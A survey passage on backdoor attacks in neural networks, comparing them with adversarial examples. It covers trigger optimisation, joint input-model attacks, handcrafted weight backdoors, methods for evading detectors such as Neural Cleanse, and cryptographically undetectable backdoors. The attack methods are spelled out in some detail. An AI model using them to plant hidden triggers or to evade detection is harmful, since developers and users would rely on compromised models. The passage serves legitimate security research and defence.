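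Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also got the nine-pixel backdoor past three defences. One limits how much unusual training examples can influence the model, which doesn't help when the malicious code adds the backdoor loss at every training step. They got past each of the other two by adding another term to the loss. To defeat Neural Cleanse, the malicious code runs Neural Cleanse's search during training, finds the best patch so far and trains the model to give the correct label despite it. The search then finds only masks larger than those it finds for a clean model, but the attacker's nine pixels still work 99.94% of the time. Accuracy falls by 0.9 points. A planted trigger can therefore survive in a model that has become harder to fool with the patches the search finds, even though a patch and a trigger have the same effect.

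They propose a defence that looks for the tampering instead of the trigger. The extra loss requires extra passes through the network, which makes the sequence of computations differ from the one untampered training code produces. A developer can compare the sequence at every step with a signed reference copy. This defence would not help against an attacker who poisons the data or publishes a model that is already backdoored.

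### Backdoors and adversarial examples side by side

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov complain that most of the backdoor literature doesn't acknowledge how closely backdoors resemble universal perturbations. They compare the attacks as follows, leaving aside a row on known defences:

| | Adversarial example for one input | Universal perturbation or patch | Backdoor from poisoned data | Backdoor from an altered model | Backdoor from altered loss code |
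|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | queries to the model, or none if any error will do | queries to the model | change the data | change the model | change the code |
| Attack modifies the model | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Access to the input at test time | required | required | required | required | optional |
| One small pattern works on all inputs | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
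| Complex behaviour | limited | no | no | no | yes |

The last column makes Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack look more different from earlier backdoors than it is. Whether a backdoor has complex behaviour depends on the labels the attacker chooses, not on how they plant it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues had already used poisoned data to make a network label each triggered digit as the next one up. Some other attacks also work without access to the input at test time, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge when they mention the green cars.

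### The case for defining a backdoor by a distinct output

These comparisons suggest defining a model as backdoored only if the trigger makes it do something an adversarial example could not. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make most of the argument for this definition but don't propose it.

They say that a pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect as an adversarial patch in a "strictly inferior threat model", because the attacker has to change the model as well as the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such backdoors are "strictly weaker" than adversarial changes to the input. Both papers say that a backdoor is more dangerous when it works on inputs the attacker has not changed, and the later one also lists complex functionality and much smaller triggers as advantages.

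Their formal definition counts a pixel pattern with a fixed label as a backdoor, as the case in which ν always returns the same label. Excluding it requires the further premise that "backdoor" should name only something an attacker can't get without tampering. An attacker can already get a fixed wrong label without tampering, by using a universal perturbation. Under that premise, the word should apply only to backdoors that perform a second task or use a trigger nobody has to add to the input, if those do require tampering.

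The number reader is the best example in favour of this view. To get the answer 10 for an image of 73 with an adversarial example, an attacker would have to read the number, add the digits and search for a perturbation that produces "10", then do it all again for an image of 58. With the backdoor, the attacker puts the same pattern on every image and the model adds the digits.

Data poisoners need a different kind of access and may never see the model, which weakens the claim that a patch backdoor needs more access. Poisoners can also choose any trigger pattern. Gao and colleagues add that backdoor triggers withstand changes in viewpoint and lighting better than adversarial examples do.

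The argument also combines new kinds of output with natural triggers, though either can occur without the other. When the model rates a review that mentions Ed Wood as positive, it gives the same label it gives to about half of all reviews. When it classifies green cars as "birds", that is also an ordinary label. Both backdoors are novel because their triggers appear in inputs that nobody has altered. A definition based strictly on the output would cover the number reader and the face counter but exclude the green cars and Ed Wood, unless it had a separate clause for natural triggers.

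### What happens to BadNets

This definition would mostly exclude the attack that made backdoors in neural networks well known. In that attack, a yellow square on a stop sign makes the network label it a speed limit sign. The wrong label is fixed, and the attacker has to stick the square on the sign. The definition would also exclude most of the blended patterns, warps and sample-specific triggers that followed, for the same reasons.

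Requiring a second rule would also divide the attacks in *BadNets*. The attack that changes every triggered digit to the next one up would count, because it has a second rule. The attack that changes triggered images of one digit to another chosen digit would not. An attacker could use the same pixels and training procedure for both, changing only which digits they poison and how they relabel them. Either attack leaves the developer with a model that someone has tampered with and can make fail at will.

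A supporter could reply that the excluded attacks could simply be called something else, such as planted vulnerabilities. That would be consistent, but it would mean renaming most of the attacks in the literature, with no clear benefit to defenders.

### Switching the task of an unaltered model

The definition also rests on the false assumption that only tampering can give a model a second task. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein had already made six ImageNet classifiers count squares without changing their weights.

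Each picture of squares measured 36 by 36 pixels. Elsayed and colleagues placed it in the centre of a 299 by 299 image and filled the rest with a pattern. They first assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers 1 to 10, so "ostrich" meant ten squares. Then they adjusted the pattern to maximise the probability of the right label over many pictures. They used the same pattern for every picture, so the attacker did not have to know how many squares a new picture contained.

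*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) states the idea compactly. Given a network that computes F, the attacker looks for an input mapping h_in and an output mapping h_out such that

G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in

where G is the task the attacker wants. In the experiment, h_in adds the frame and h_out translates "ostrich" into 10.

| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% |
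| Reading handwritten digits | 95.0% to 97.5% |
| Reading digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8% to 97.2% |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% to 69.1% |

The shuffled digits look nothing like photographs, so the networks weren't just relying on a resemblance between the old task and the new one. Their original training still mattered, because most networks with random weights reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on ordinary digits. Adversarial training, a common defence in which a network learns from adversarial examples, made almost no difference.

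Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish this work from their own because the perturbation "covers almost 90% of the image". In the square-counting experiment it covered more than 98%, which is very different from switching off one pixel in someone else's photograph. But Elsayed and colleagues also made the digit task work, at lower accuracy, with much smaller patterns and with nearly imperceptible ones, so the difference in size is one of degree. In their table, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also list complex behaviour as possible for adversarial examples made for one input but not for universal perturbations, although Elsayed and colleagues used one pattern for all inputs.

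A model that can perform a second task has not necessarily been altered, but reprogramming doesn't show that an attacker could do everything a backdoor does without tampering with the model. The reprogrammed networks had learned 1,000 classes from a very large collection of photographs, and a face counter with five outputs may be much harder to reprogram. The attacker also supplied the whole image, rather than making the model misread someone else's input. The likely use is stealing computation, for example by making a photo service solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

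Elsayed and colleagues also explain why reprogramming can't work on a linear model, and the explanation applies to backdoors too. If the output depends on a weighted sum of the input x and the attacker's pattern θ, the sum splits into v·x + u·θ. The pattern adds a constant, which can push the model towards one answer but can't change how it processes x. The small classifier with the inputs x1, x2 and t is linear in this sense. Setting t can make it answer "go" but can't make it swap "go" and "stop". A fixed-label backdoor therefore needs only a linear model, while a backdoor that swaps the labels needs a network in which the trigger changes how the rest of the input is processed. Adversarial reprogramming and the number reader both rely on this second mechanism.

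### A classifier has no new labels to give

A backdoor in a classifier cannot produce a literally distinct output, because the list of labels is fixed and, by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition, the backdoor has to use labels from that list. A triggered image of 73 gets the label 10, which is also the correct label for an image of 10. An adversarial example might produce the same label for any single input. The backdoor can still be distinct in its mapping, the rule that connects many triggered inputs to their outputs.

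The function ν makes it possible to compare these rules:

| Backdoor | Rule for triggered inputs | What the attacker's label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign | always "speed limit" | nothing |
| Next digit up | correct label plus one, with 9 becoming 0 | the correct label |
| Number reader | sum or product of the digits | the correct label |
| Face counter | which of four people is present | the image itself |

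Only the face counter's triggered output contains information that the main task's answer does not. Anyone who knows that the number reader's correct answer is 73 can work out the triggered answer, but nobody can work out who is in a room from the number of faces. The digit attack of 2017 qualifies as "distinct" if the word means a rule that isn't constant, but the face counter is the only one of these attacks that qualifies if the output has to carry new information about the input.

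Even when a backdoor switches the task, only someone who knows the code can tell that the output has a different meaning. If an attendance display receives the answer "3", it shows three people, while the attacker reads the number as the name of one of them. Similarly, Elsayed and colleagues' "ostrich" means ten squares only to someone who has the list matching labels to counts.

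## 2018 to 2022: triggers built by adversarial optimisation

The BadNets attackers chose a yellow square first and relied on training to make the network respond to it. From 2018, attackers also started with an existing network and used gradient search, as in generating adversarial examples, to find a pattern it already responded to. They then altered the network to strengthen that response. Such a trigger works partly through features that a clean model already uses and partly through the tampering.

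### Building a trigger for a chosen neuron

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who downloads a published network and can change its weights but has none of its training data. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants a face recognition network to identify anyone who carries the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley.

The attacker begins with the trigger's shape and position, such as the outline of the Apple logo, and leaves its pixel values open. The next step is to choose a neuron in one of the inner layers. Some neurons are hard to excite from the trigger's region, so the attacker takes the one whose connections to the previous layer have the largest total absolute weight. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels inside the outline to minimise

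cost = (v₁ - n₁(x))² + (v₂ - n₂(x))² + ...

Here n₁(x) is the activation of the first chosen neuron, v₁ is a high value the attacker wants it to reach, and the later terms cover any further neurons. In the paper's illustration, a plain logo gives the neuron a value of 0.1 and the optimised logo gives it 10. The network is still unchanged at this point. The search works like the one for the toaster patch, except that it targets an inner neuron instead of an output label.

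The attacker creates substitute data for retraining the network by starting from an average of many faces and adjusting its pixels until the network assigns it to one particular person with high confidence. They repeat this for every person the network can identify. Most of these images look nothing like the people they stand for, but they work almost as well as real photographs. The attacker adds each image to the training data twice, once with its own label and once with the trigger and Buckley's label, then retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output.

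Liu and colleagues attacked five networks, one each for recognising faces, recognising spoken numbers, estimating age, rating the attitude of sentences and steering a simulated car. Error on normal inputs rose by 2.35 percentage points on average. The triggers worked on 96.58% of inputs from the original datasets and 97.15% of inputs from other sources. The face trigger covered 7% of the image and was 70% transparent.

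Two failed designs help explain the result. An arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger because it excited many neurons slightly and none strongly. The BadNets attackers could use arbitrary patterns, but they controlled the whole training process and had real data. Liu and colleagues also tried optimising the logo to excite the target person's output directly, which is close to making an adversarial patch. This did very poorly, which they attribute to the weak existing connection between that region of the image and the output. At this size and transparency, the attack needed both the network's existing response and the retraining.

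### Optimising the input and the model together

The Trojaning Attack fixes the trigger before it changes the weights. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, optimise both at once. For each input x₀ that the attacker wants misclassified as t, they look for a changed input x and a changed model θ that solve

min over θ of the average over x₀ of [ min over x of ℓ(x, t; θ) ]

where ℓ is the loss for the attacker's label. The input x must stay within a distance ε of x₀. The model θ must stay within δ of the original model, measured by how much its predictions change on a set of reference inputs.

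If δ is 0, the attacker can't change the model, and the problem for a single input is to find an adversarial example. If ε is 0, the attacker can't change the input and has to poison the model so that it misclassifies particular unaltered inputs. In a standard backdoor, both limits are above zero, and all inputs receive the same change and share the same label t. In this framework, the trigger is a universal perturbation to which the attacker has adapted the model.

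The attacker wants the attack to succeed, the input to look unchanged and the model to behave normally on other inputs. No attack can achieve all three perfectly, because success requires changing the input or the model. But an attacker can make a smaller change to one by making a larger change to the other. Pang and colleagues do this by alternately taking a gradient step on the input and updating the model.

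They report that the two changes reinforce each other, in experiments that include a skin cancer screening network. For example, suppose the target label's score must rise by 6, and the rise equals the strength of the pattern times the network's weight on it. With the original weight of 1, the pattern needs a strength of 6. If the attacker raises the weight to 3, a strength of 2 is enough. The same increase in weight also raises the score more when the pattern is stronger. An attacker can use this to make a trigger smaller or more transparent, or to make the model harder for automated detectors to recognise.

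This makes it harder to define a backdoor by its origin. An attack with δ = 0 involves no tampering, but the framework has no natural threshold above zero at which an attack becomes a backdoor. An attacker could start with a universal perturbation that works on 80% of images and adjust the weights slightly to reach 99%. The attacker would then have altered the model to respond to a trigger that already worked on most images.

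### A trigger that switches off robustness

*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) introduces a backdoor attack called AdvTrojan. To cause an error, the attacker must add both the backdoor trigger and an adversarial perturbation to the input.

Without the trigger, the infected model behaves like one that has gone through adversarial training, so it resists adversarial examples. With the trigger, it behaves like an ordinary network, which is accurate on clean images but easy to fool. The attacker first trains an ordinary network and records its output scores on triggered images, then uses those scores as the labels for the same images in the poisoned training data. A network that learns to reproduce another network's scores also picks up its weaknesses, which the researchers call "vulnerability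 distillation". The poisoned examples made up 10% to 20% of the training data.

On three image datasets, the infected model had almost the same accuracy as an uninfected adversarially trained model, both on clean images and on adversarial examples without the trigger. These results would have reassured a developer who tested the model's robustness. But when Liu and colleagues added the trigger and then a perturbation, the infected model's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

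Neural Cleanse missed most of the infected classes, including all of those on CIFAR-10. This is expected because Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that sends images to one label, which this trigger does not do. STRIP missed more than 30% of the attack inputs even when allowed to reject 10% of clean ones.

The attacker has less control over the wrong label than with an ordinary backdoor. On MNIST, attempts to make the model output "0" succeeded 9.62% of the time, compared with 71.79% for "8". The adversarial perturbation determines the label, so the attack is limited by how easily a perturbation can reach each class.

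### Strengthening the target class

An adversarial trigger can also make clean-label poisoning more efficient. In *Narcissus* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only some examples of the target class. The attacker trains a substitute network f and looks for one small perturbation r that minimises the average of

ℓ(f(x + r), t)

over images x that already belong to the target class t. An ordinary targeted adversarial example pushes an image of another class towards t. This perturbation instead makes images of class t look even more typical of their class to the network. The attacker adds it to a few of them and leaves their labels alone.

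Poisoning at most 0.05% of the training set, or 25 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, was enough to make the trained model classify triggered images from other classes as the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry had needed about 300 images for the faint four-corner trigger of their label-consistent attack.

The low number makes sense if the trigger resembles features that the network would learn for the target class anyway. The poisoned images then only have to strengthen an existing response. But adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, so the trigger might also move some images towards the target class in a model trained on clean data.

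### Running the trigger on a clean model

A researcher can measure how much of a trigger's effect comes from tampering by running the same trigger on a clean model with the same architecture. Each model is tested with and without the trigger, giving four measurements. The change the trigger causes in the clean model is the natural part of the effect, and any additional change in the altered model comes from the tampering.

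The illustration in the *Trojaning Attack* paper has numbers that suit this calculation. The optimised logo raises the neuron from 0.1 to 10, and retraining raises the weight from the neuron to the target label from 0.5 to 1. If everything else stays the same, the neuron contributes the following amounts to the target label's score:

| | Plain logo | Optimised logo | Effect of optimising the logo |
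|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.05 | 5 | 4.95 |
| After retraining | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |

Half of the final effect was already present in the unaltered network. If the target label needs a contribution of 7 to beat the correct label, the trigger would fail every time on the clean model and succeed every time on the retrained one. Comparing only success rates would then wrongly attribute the whole effect to the tampering, so a good control compares scores as well as labels.

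Success rates should also be compared with a baseline without the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's clean model rated 53% of the reviews with Ed Wood's name as positive, but about half of all reviews are positive, so this is little evidence that the name affects a model without a backdoor.

Triggers that the attacker chose arbitrarily usually have little effect on a clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's nine-pixel pattern had a success rate of 0% on the clean model. In the version of BadNets with random wrong labels, the yellow square slightly lowered the clean model's accuracy, so about a tenth of the backdoored model's drop in accuracy would have happened without tampering.

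As a control, Liu and colleagues added the trigger from AdvTrojan, the combined attack, to images at several strengths and gave them to an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network and the infected one. The trigger didn't change the accuracy of any of them. It changed the inner features of the two clean networks slightly and almost evenly, but strongly amplified a small group of features in the infected network. The researchers identify these features with the vulnerability to adversarial perturbations.

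The result of a control also depends on which clean model the researcher chooses. AdvTrojan seems to add very little when compared with an ordinary network, because an ordinary network misclassifies adversarial examples without any trigger. But the victim believes they have an adversarially trained network, and compared with one of those, the tampering causes most of the misclassifications.

### Trapdoors for adversarial attacks

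If backdoors and adversarial examples exploit similar weaknesses, a search for adversarial examples should sometimes find a planted trigger. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a defence, in which the model's owner plants a backdoor, called a trapdoor, for attackers to discover.

In the version that protects one label, the trapdoor is a faint square of 6 by 6 pixels, blended into the image at 10% strength. The owner trains the model to give the protected label to any image with the square, then averages the activations that many such images produce just before the output layer to get the trapdoor's signature. For each new input, the owner measures the cosine similarity between its activations and the signature, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and flags the input if the similarity is above a threshold.

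Shan and colleagues tested their trapdoor defence against six methods of making adversarial examples, on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. With a trapdoor for every label, the defence detected at least 94% of the adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 5% of clean images. This worked even for the face model, which needed 1,283 trapdoors. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points.

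In a traffic sign model without a trapdoor, the same comparison didn't clearly separate adversarial examples from normal images, so the trapdoor had changed where the searches ended. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the loss. An attacker looks for a small change that lowers the loss for the target label, and the trapdoor creates a large region of low loss close to ordinary images.

They also made adversarial examples on clean models and tested them on the matching models with trapdoors. At most 3% produced the intended label. They conclude that the trapdoor had changed the model enough to stop adversarial examples from transferring. But examples aimed at a particular label often transfer poorly between any two models, so this figure would be more informative alongside the transfer rate between two clean models.

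A trapdoor diverts searches for adversarial examples but doesn't remove the model's other weaknesses. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, designed a search for adversarial examples whose activations differ as much as possible from the trapdoor's signature. On MNIST, these examples evaded the basic defence nearly 90% of the time, which fell to about 40% when the defender compared only a random 5% of the neurons. The original searches had found the trapdoor because it was the easiest route to the target label, but Carlini's search found other routes.

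### Backdoors that adversarial searches miss

The attraction may come from training on poisoned examples rather than from the backdoor itself. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) tested this by writing backdoors directly into a network's weights.

The attacker starts with a trained network and switches off its neurons one at a time to find those it doesn't need. From these, they choose the neurons that respond most differently to clean and triggered images, and increase the weights leading into them until the two sets of responses hardly overlap. They then strengthen the connections from these neurons to the target label. In convolutional networks, they can also replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, because a filter responds most strongly to an image patch that resembles it. For deeper networks, they optimise the trigger too,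 much as in the Trojaning Attack.

These backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and reduced clean accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. The attacker needed only 50 to 250 sample images.

Hong and colleagues then made adversarial examples for ten poisoned and ten handcrafted models on each of two datasets, without aiming for any particular label. The poisoned models tended to give these images the backdoor's target label, but the handcrafted models did not.

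They also tried to recover the triggers. They ran an adversarial search on 16 images, cut out the resulting 4 by 4 patch and pasted it onto the whole test set. The table shows how often the recovered patches produced the target label:

| Network and dataset | Poisoned models | Handcrafted models |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, house numbers | 70% to 97% | 18% to 19% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 44% to 91% | 13% |
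| Convolutional, house numbers | 44% to 47% | 20% to 23% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 14% to 18% | 15% to 16% |

Their explanation is that poisoning creates a broad region of low loss around the trigger, which a gradient search can easily find, while handcrafting creates a narrow one. Both kinds of model had working backdoors, so a backdoor doesn't require a link between adversarial errors and the target label. Poisoned models don't always have this link either. The searches found almost nothing in the convolutional CIFAR-10 models, and Karayalçin and colleagues later found no similarity between adversarial changes and BadNets patches in vision transformers.

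### Adversarial-example detectors on triggered inputs

In *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared triggered images with adversarial examples by applying four adversarial-example detectors to the triggered images.

Model mutation adds random noise to the weights and checks whether the label changes. The activation space method predicts a label from each layer's activations and looks for unusual changes in that label between layers. Kernel density estimation measures how close an input's activations are to those of normal images with the same predicted label. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances to an input's nearest neighbours to measure how unusual its surroundings are.

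The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen malicious input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first number in each cell is for adversarial examples and the second is for triggered images.

| Model | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
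| Digits | 0.98, 0.93 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.97 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.85, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.99 |
| Faces, square trigger | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.81, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.76 |

Jin and colleagues found adversarial and triggered images very hard to tell apart in the activation space test. The early layers processed both like images of the original class, and the deeper layers switched to the wrong label. However, any small change that overrides an otherwise normal image might produce this pattern, whatever the cause of the weakness.

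Model mutation, which adds noise to a network's weights, affected adversarial examples and triggered images differently. A little noise changed the labels of many adversarial examples, but triggered images kept their labels even under much more noise, which changed the labels of most clean images. To detect triggers, Jin and colleagues therefore had to reverse the test and flag inputs whose labels were unusually stable. Detectors that blur or otherwise transform the input also failed on triggered images, because the triggers still worked afterwards.

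The researchers infer that triggered images lie much further from the boundary between classes. However, their main comparison exaggerates the contrast because it used an adversarial attack that searches for the smallest change that works, which leaves the image close to the boundary. A conspicuous adversarial patch optimised for high confidence might be as stable as a trigger.

### Robust models that learn triggers more easily

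In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu found that defending a network against adversarial examples made backdoors easier to plant. If the two attacks relied on the same weakness, the defence should have made backdoors harder to plant. They stamped a small pattern on 5% of the training images, all from the target class and with correct labels, and compared ordinary with adversarial training.

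| Dataset | Accuracy on adversarial examples, ordinary and adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0%, 93.4% | 17.2%, 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0%, 48.9% | 64.1%, 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1%, 18.4% | 3.9%, 65.4% |

A method that gives provable guarantees against small perturbations had the same side effect, raising backdoor success on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only rules out triggers smaller than the perturbations it covers.

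Weng and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the features that each network uses. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that a small perturbation can erase and more on features that survive it, such as a solid sticker. This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also strengthened a trigger that they describe as a non-robust feature. That trigger removes the blue from a small region, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

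Adversarial training may also help the attacker more directly. At each step, it changes the training images to make their correct labels harder to predict. Turner and colleagues had done the same to their poisoned images in advance, so that the network would rely on the trigger instead of the object. If this is the main cause, the trade-off should be weaker for attacks that change the labels, because the object already doesn't match the label.

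Two of the early detectors also failed on the robust networks. Poisoning 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set means poisoning half of the target class, so about half of the images removed from that class at random would be poisoned. Of the images that spectral signatures removed, 50.1% were poisoned. When the attacker poisoned 1% or 0.5% of the training set, the figures were 10.6% and 5.2%, again almost the same as for random removal, and activation clustering did no better.

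Neural Cleanse repaired adversarially trained networks more effectively than ordinary ones. With a complex watermark as the trigger, the repair reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, the search for the trigger also recovered a pattern that partly resembled the watermark. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker had changed the labels only for the ordinary network.

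## 2022 to 2025: formal definitions and backdoors that cannot be detected

Until 2022, researchers usually called a backdoor stealthy if it evaded existing detectors, so a new detector could overturn the claim. Theorists then defined what it means for a backdoor to evade every detector, and built backdoors that meet the definition under cryptographic assumptions. These backdoors cause only wrong labels, so they are also a test of whether a backdoor needs a distinct output.

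### Backdoor and Activate

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

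In their definition, an honest company runs a training algorithm called Train. A dishonest one runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier h and a secret key bk. A further algorithm, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x' such that

‖x - x'‖ ≤ γ and h(x') = -h(x)

where the two labels are 1 and -1, and γ limits the size of the change.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifiers that Backdoor returns from those that Train returns. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n. The definition allows such an algorithm to do better than guessing only by an amount that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. Black-box undetectability covers algorithms that can only query the classifier, while white-box undetectability covers those that also see every weight.

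The three-input classifier with the extra input t fails both tests, because anyone can raise t and see the answer change, or read the weight of 10.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor. They divide the input's numbers into n groups and choose a secret pattern of n bits, one for each group. The altered network checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match the pattern, the network gives the attacker's label, and otherwise it classifies the input normally. For a randomly chosen pattern, the chance that a given input matches is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 10¹⁵ for n = 50. The attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who inspects the network can find the pattern and use it too.

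They fix this with a digital signature. The owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key, but nobody else can feasibly forge one. The altered network treats each input as a message w, a bit y and a string σ. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the network outputs (-1)^y. Otherwise, its output is unchanged. To activate the backdoor, the attacker picks y, signs w and y, and writes the signature into the input.

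The network contains only the public key, so even someone who reads every weight can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one either, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. The construction works for any model. However, a reader of the weights might recognise the part that checks signatures, so the proof covers only black-box undetectability.

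Retraining does not always remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into a slightly deeper one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* applies the signature lock to image classifiers by hiding the message and signature in the lowest bits of chosen pixels. The checker is a separate block beside the network, so a user who inspected the system would notice it. The paper also uses the lock for legitimate purposes, such as proving who owns a model or giving correct predictions only to authorised users.

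### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The honest algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and never changes them. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

The attacker instead draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·bk is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding bk to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which changes the sign of every term and therefore of the label. If gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, for example, the cosine is 0.81 before the shift and about -0.81 after it.

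Telling the rigged vectors from ordinary ones would require solving continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. The attacker uses the client's data and follows the training procedure, rigging only the random numbers. A client who verified every step of the computation would still miss the backdoor unless they also controlled the source of randomness. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

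Unlike the signature lock, this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other to get the key.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their model was 68.8% accurate on clean data, against 68.4% for one without the backdoor. The real key flipped 86.9% of predictions at first and at least 99.8% after they tightened one parameter. None of their six statistical tests distinguished the two models. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because they didn't show that the tests could catch a detectable backdoor. They also used at most 128 input dimensions and don't claim that the problem is cryptographically hard at that size.

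### Four differences from adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues give four reasons why their backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples:

- An attacker can plant one even if the honest training algorithm produces classifiers with no adversarial examples at all.
- Anyone might exploit a natural adversarial example, but activating the backdoor takes a secret key.
- The backdoor can enter through the random numbers even when the client has verified the training.
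- The change to the input is far smaller, about d^ε for a small ε > 0, against about √d for natural adversarial examples in d dimensions.

With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the changes in the last comparison have sizes 10 and 100, ignoring constants. The larger figure, √d, comes from theorems showing that a random point is very likely to lie within about that distance of a classifier's boundary. It is only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, and many real classifiers err after much smaller changes.

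The claim about the key also fails for one of their own constructions, the Fourier-feature backdoor. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder against it. The key may add little for a single input. In Collins and colleagues' control experiment, a random fake key flipped 48.9% of predictions, so an outsider who tried a few random vectors would probably find one that worked. The real key's advantage is that the same vector works on nearly every input.

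An undetectable backdoor doesn't always give its owner exclusive power to make the model err. It does if the honestly trained model is robust, because an outsider who could efficiently find an adversarial example in the backdoored model could use it to tell that model from the robust one, which contradicts undetectability. If adversarial examples are already easy to find in honest models, this argument doesn't rule out outsiders finding them in the backdoored model.

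A signature lock planted in a robust classifier is the important case for the debate about definitions. Its only effect is a wrong label, so a definition that requires a distinct output, such as a second task of the kind Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built, would exclude it. Yet the attack differs from an adversarial example because it depends on a planted change and a secret key. No adversarial example could have this effect on the honest classifier, and nobody without the key can cause it in the altered one.

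### Later constructions and their assumptions

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* extends the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n inputs to m values. The attacker picks a secret vector z with entries of 1 and -1, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input changes it greatly but hardly changes the output, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. This could let two very different images pass as the same.

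The distributions of rigged and honest models are so close that even an algorithm with unlimited computing power can distinguish them with an advantage of only about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Honest models also contain such pairs of inputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The same weights could therefore come from honest or dishonest training, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing z.

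*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a backdoor in ordinary pretrained image classifiers. The attacker changes some weights along a secret direction that involves few coordinates, then adds random noise to hide the change. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, averaged 0.12 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

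The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has received similar noise. Honest developers don't normally add such noise before publishing a model, so a defender might treat it as suspicious. Accuracy on clean images also fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, and a drop near 8 points could alert a user who knew what accuracy to expect.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a much wider class of models by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Honest models must be obfuscated too, and the method is still far too slow for practical use.

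| Backdoor | What the attacker rigs | Who cannot detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature lock | the network's structure | efficient algorithms that only query the model | one-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | random numbers | efficient algorithms that see the weights | lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features | random numbers | efficient algorithms that see the weights | planted clique is hard |
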